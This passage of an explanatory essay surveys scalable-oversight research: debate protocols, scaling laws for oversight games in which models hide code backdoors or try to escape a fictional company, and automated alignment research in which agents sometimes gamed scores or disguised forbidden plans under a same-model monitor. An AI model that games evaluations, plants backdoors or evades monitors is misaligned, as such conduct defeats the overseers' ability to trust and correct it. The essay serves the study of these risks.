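If Alice has hidden a fault that nobody can locate, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does.

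But an honest Alice may also lose. Suppose her argument is correct but depends on 1,000 claims all being true. If Bob gives each claim a 99.9% probability and treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is only about 37%, and Alice will struggle to show that 99.9% should have been 100%. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. In the programming example, Alice could provide many overlapping tests, so that little depends on any single one. People using this protocol will sometimes reject a correct answer because its only known proof is unstable, but that is usually a safer mistake than accepting a wrong answer.

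The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now among the paper's six authors.

### Debates before real judges

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues held debates about short stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. For AI judges weaker than the debaters, the figures were 76% and 48%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tried a wider range of tasks with AI judges. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with debate than alone. So part of the benefit in the story experiments probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judges had not seen.

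Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people commonly use AI this way, accepting or rejecting a single model's answer. In many experiments, however, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it might be in practice.

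*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that handicap. One AI proposed its own solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy version had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The table shows the change in a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

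| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

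The first row is the most relevant to the claim that only an equal can judge a system. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, a fifth as many as the debater, but a critic's help still made it better at judging the debater's solutions. In the first three rows, judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the last two, the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

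Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked its claims. In the two critic-judge pairings that failed, judges checked much less after seeing a critique and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so the long exchange about the library version may be unusual, at least for tasks in which a good critic can state the problem at once.

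*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, each in three turns of up to 100 words. Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges picked the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

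These are real gains, but 57.6% is not far above chance, and a company could hardly approve a power station on that basis. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the benefit carries over.

In the same study, debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%. Both models were right most of the time before the debate, so they had less room to improve than the people did. Another approach may suit weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AIs work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on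 average and made stronger judges slightly worse.

Developers could also use debate during training by rewarding the debater that convinces the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained this way did less reward hacking than models trained on an AI judge's ratings alone. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Carro and colleagues describe another 2026 experiment, in which debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank them for production use.

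### How success falls as the gap grows

Most of these experiments compare one or two judges with one or two debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the result changes with the difference in ability. They had language models play four games, in each of which a Guard tries to stop an opponent called Houdini:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them.
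- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after hearing two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a harmful function in a program and the Guard looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, and another AI decides what happens.

Each model got one Elo rating as Guard and another as Houdini, and the researchers plotted these against the model's general rating on a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They then estimated how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and they fell further for larger gaps. The figure for Debate is close to the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin.

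The trends with model capability are more encouraging than the overall results. In Debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often, but only because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors fooled the Guard no more often than those of weaker models. However, the models were following instructions to misbehave in fairly simple games, so the results may be a poor guide to a system with its own reasons to deceive and months to prepare.

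The estimates for a 400-point gap already allow for intermediate steps. People could use a trusted system to supervise a slightly stronger one, then use that one to supervise the next. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole chain holds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance that one step succeeds. Four links that each hold with probability 0.9 all hold about 66% of the time, and ten such links about 35%.

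Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but all of them have to succeed. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. If equally skilled players each win half the time, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each step succeeds 36% of the time, but all four succeed only 1.7% of the time, so the chain does worse than the single step. Now suppose the rules favour the overseer by 400 points. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time, a chain of two steps 58%, and a chain of four 52%. Engels and colleagues find that intermediate steps can help a great deal when the gap is much larger and the rules strongly favour the overseer. Finding checks that favour the checker therefore matters more than making the chain longer.

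Multiplying the probabilities may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that no failure is repaired. If people noticed and repaired half of the failures in time, each of the four links would hold 95% of the time, and the whole chain 81% of the time. The links may also depend on each other. If all four always held or failed together, the chain would hold 90% of the time, the same as a single link.

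### Handing over the research

Some developers already delegate much of the checking to AI. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic that used Petri and also delegated the research to AI. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and saw the score.

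For all ten faults, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then gave 28 people with AI safety experience up to eight hours each to propose methods. On the seven faults these people chose, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, which could try about 150 methods and learn from the scores, whereas the people submitted an idea and never saw its score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

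They also tested the case most relevant here, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on Epoch's index of capabilities. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts by Sonnet 5, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten faults. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its best attempt, so 65% is probably somewhat too high. The two models also differed very little in ability.

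The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, agents copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. But the agents, the monitor that approved their code, and the final review of suspected cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the model was checking its own work. Anthropic's index of how much of its research is led by AI has a similar weakness, because the company's own models supply the ratings.

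Research agents do worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked agents to use the original scientists' ideas to write follow-ups to 15 papers from American national laboratories. The results were unreliable and incomplete, partly because the agents checked their own work too leniently. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that papers by AI agents could look competitive to reviewers who saw only the manuscript. Closer inspection found fabrication in 77% of the papers by the agent Kimi Code, and results that didn't match the agent's own files in only 5% of those by Codex. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes current agents as closer to engineering optimizers than to fully autonomous researchers.

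### Who checks the checker

People who use an AI to judge a system they can't judge themselves also need a way to judge that AI. One way is to test it on work whose quality they already know. For example, someone can hide a fault in a program and see whether the AI finds it, which takes far less skill than finding the fault themselves. Engels and colleagues' Backdoor Code game works this way. Such tests measure how well the AI finds the kinds of fault that somebody thought of planting.

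Using several checkers is another answer, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested whether they do. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if they have nothing in common, since both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. A measure of similarity has to subtract this chance agreement:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

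If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a version that also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

The researchers first had nine models mark 39 other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

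They then compared 130 models, each only with models from other developers, and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Using a checker from a different company may therefore not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. Similarity also limits weak-to-strong training, where pupils gained most when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's.

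*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains how shared errors could make a safety assessment overconfident. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all miss the fault if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. The overall assessment could therefore be far too confident even if each study reported its own uncertainty correctly. Having AI write a thousand more studies would not help if they relied on the same assumption.

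Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI intends to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but with a dangerous system, they might not be discovered until it is released.

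The strongest reply is that much useful work doesn't depend on such judgements. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests could measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about faults that those tests couldn't measure. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to research that is hard to supervise. People can also do some of the checking themselves. A human reviewer who is less accurate than an AI may still catch things it misses, as long as the two make different mistakes.

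### Predictions made by AI

AI could also help people with prediction itself. The simplest question about a system is whether it will succeed at a task. If predicting a system requires a mind as capable as the system, a model should have an advantage in predicting its own success.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, though most could to some extent distinguish tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

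The researchers then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Each model could do about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfectly predicting its own success would earn 50 cents per contract. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and by the fifth contract was accepting about half the time, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. On longer software repairs, Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reason before answering predicted no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may predict their own success better.

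The models made sensible decisions given the probabilities they stated, so their main problem was that those probabilities were too high. An outsider can correct for that without being able to do the tasks. If a model has succeeded at only 60% of the tasks it gave an 80% chance, a user who sees "80%" can plan for 60%, as long as the new task resembles the old ones.

AI systems have done better at forecasting events in the wider world. In 2026 one won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. People who would have lost to it can still check its forecasts once the events have happened. They could also ask it what the next generation of AI will be able to do, and score its answers within a year or two. But if they asked how far machine intelligence will eventually go, they would have no outcome to check its probability against, so they couldn't tell whether its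 excellent record on other questions applies to this one.
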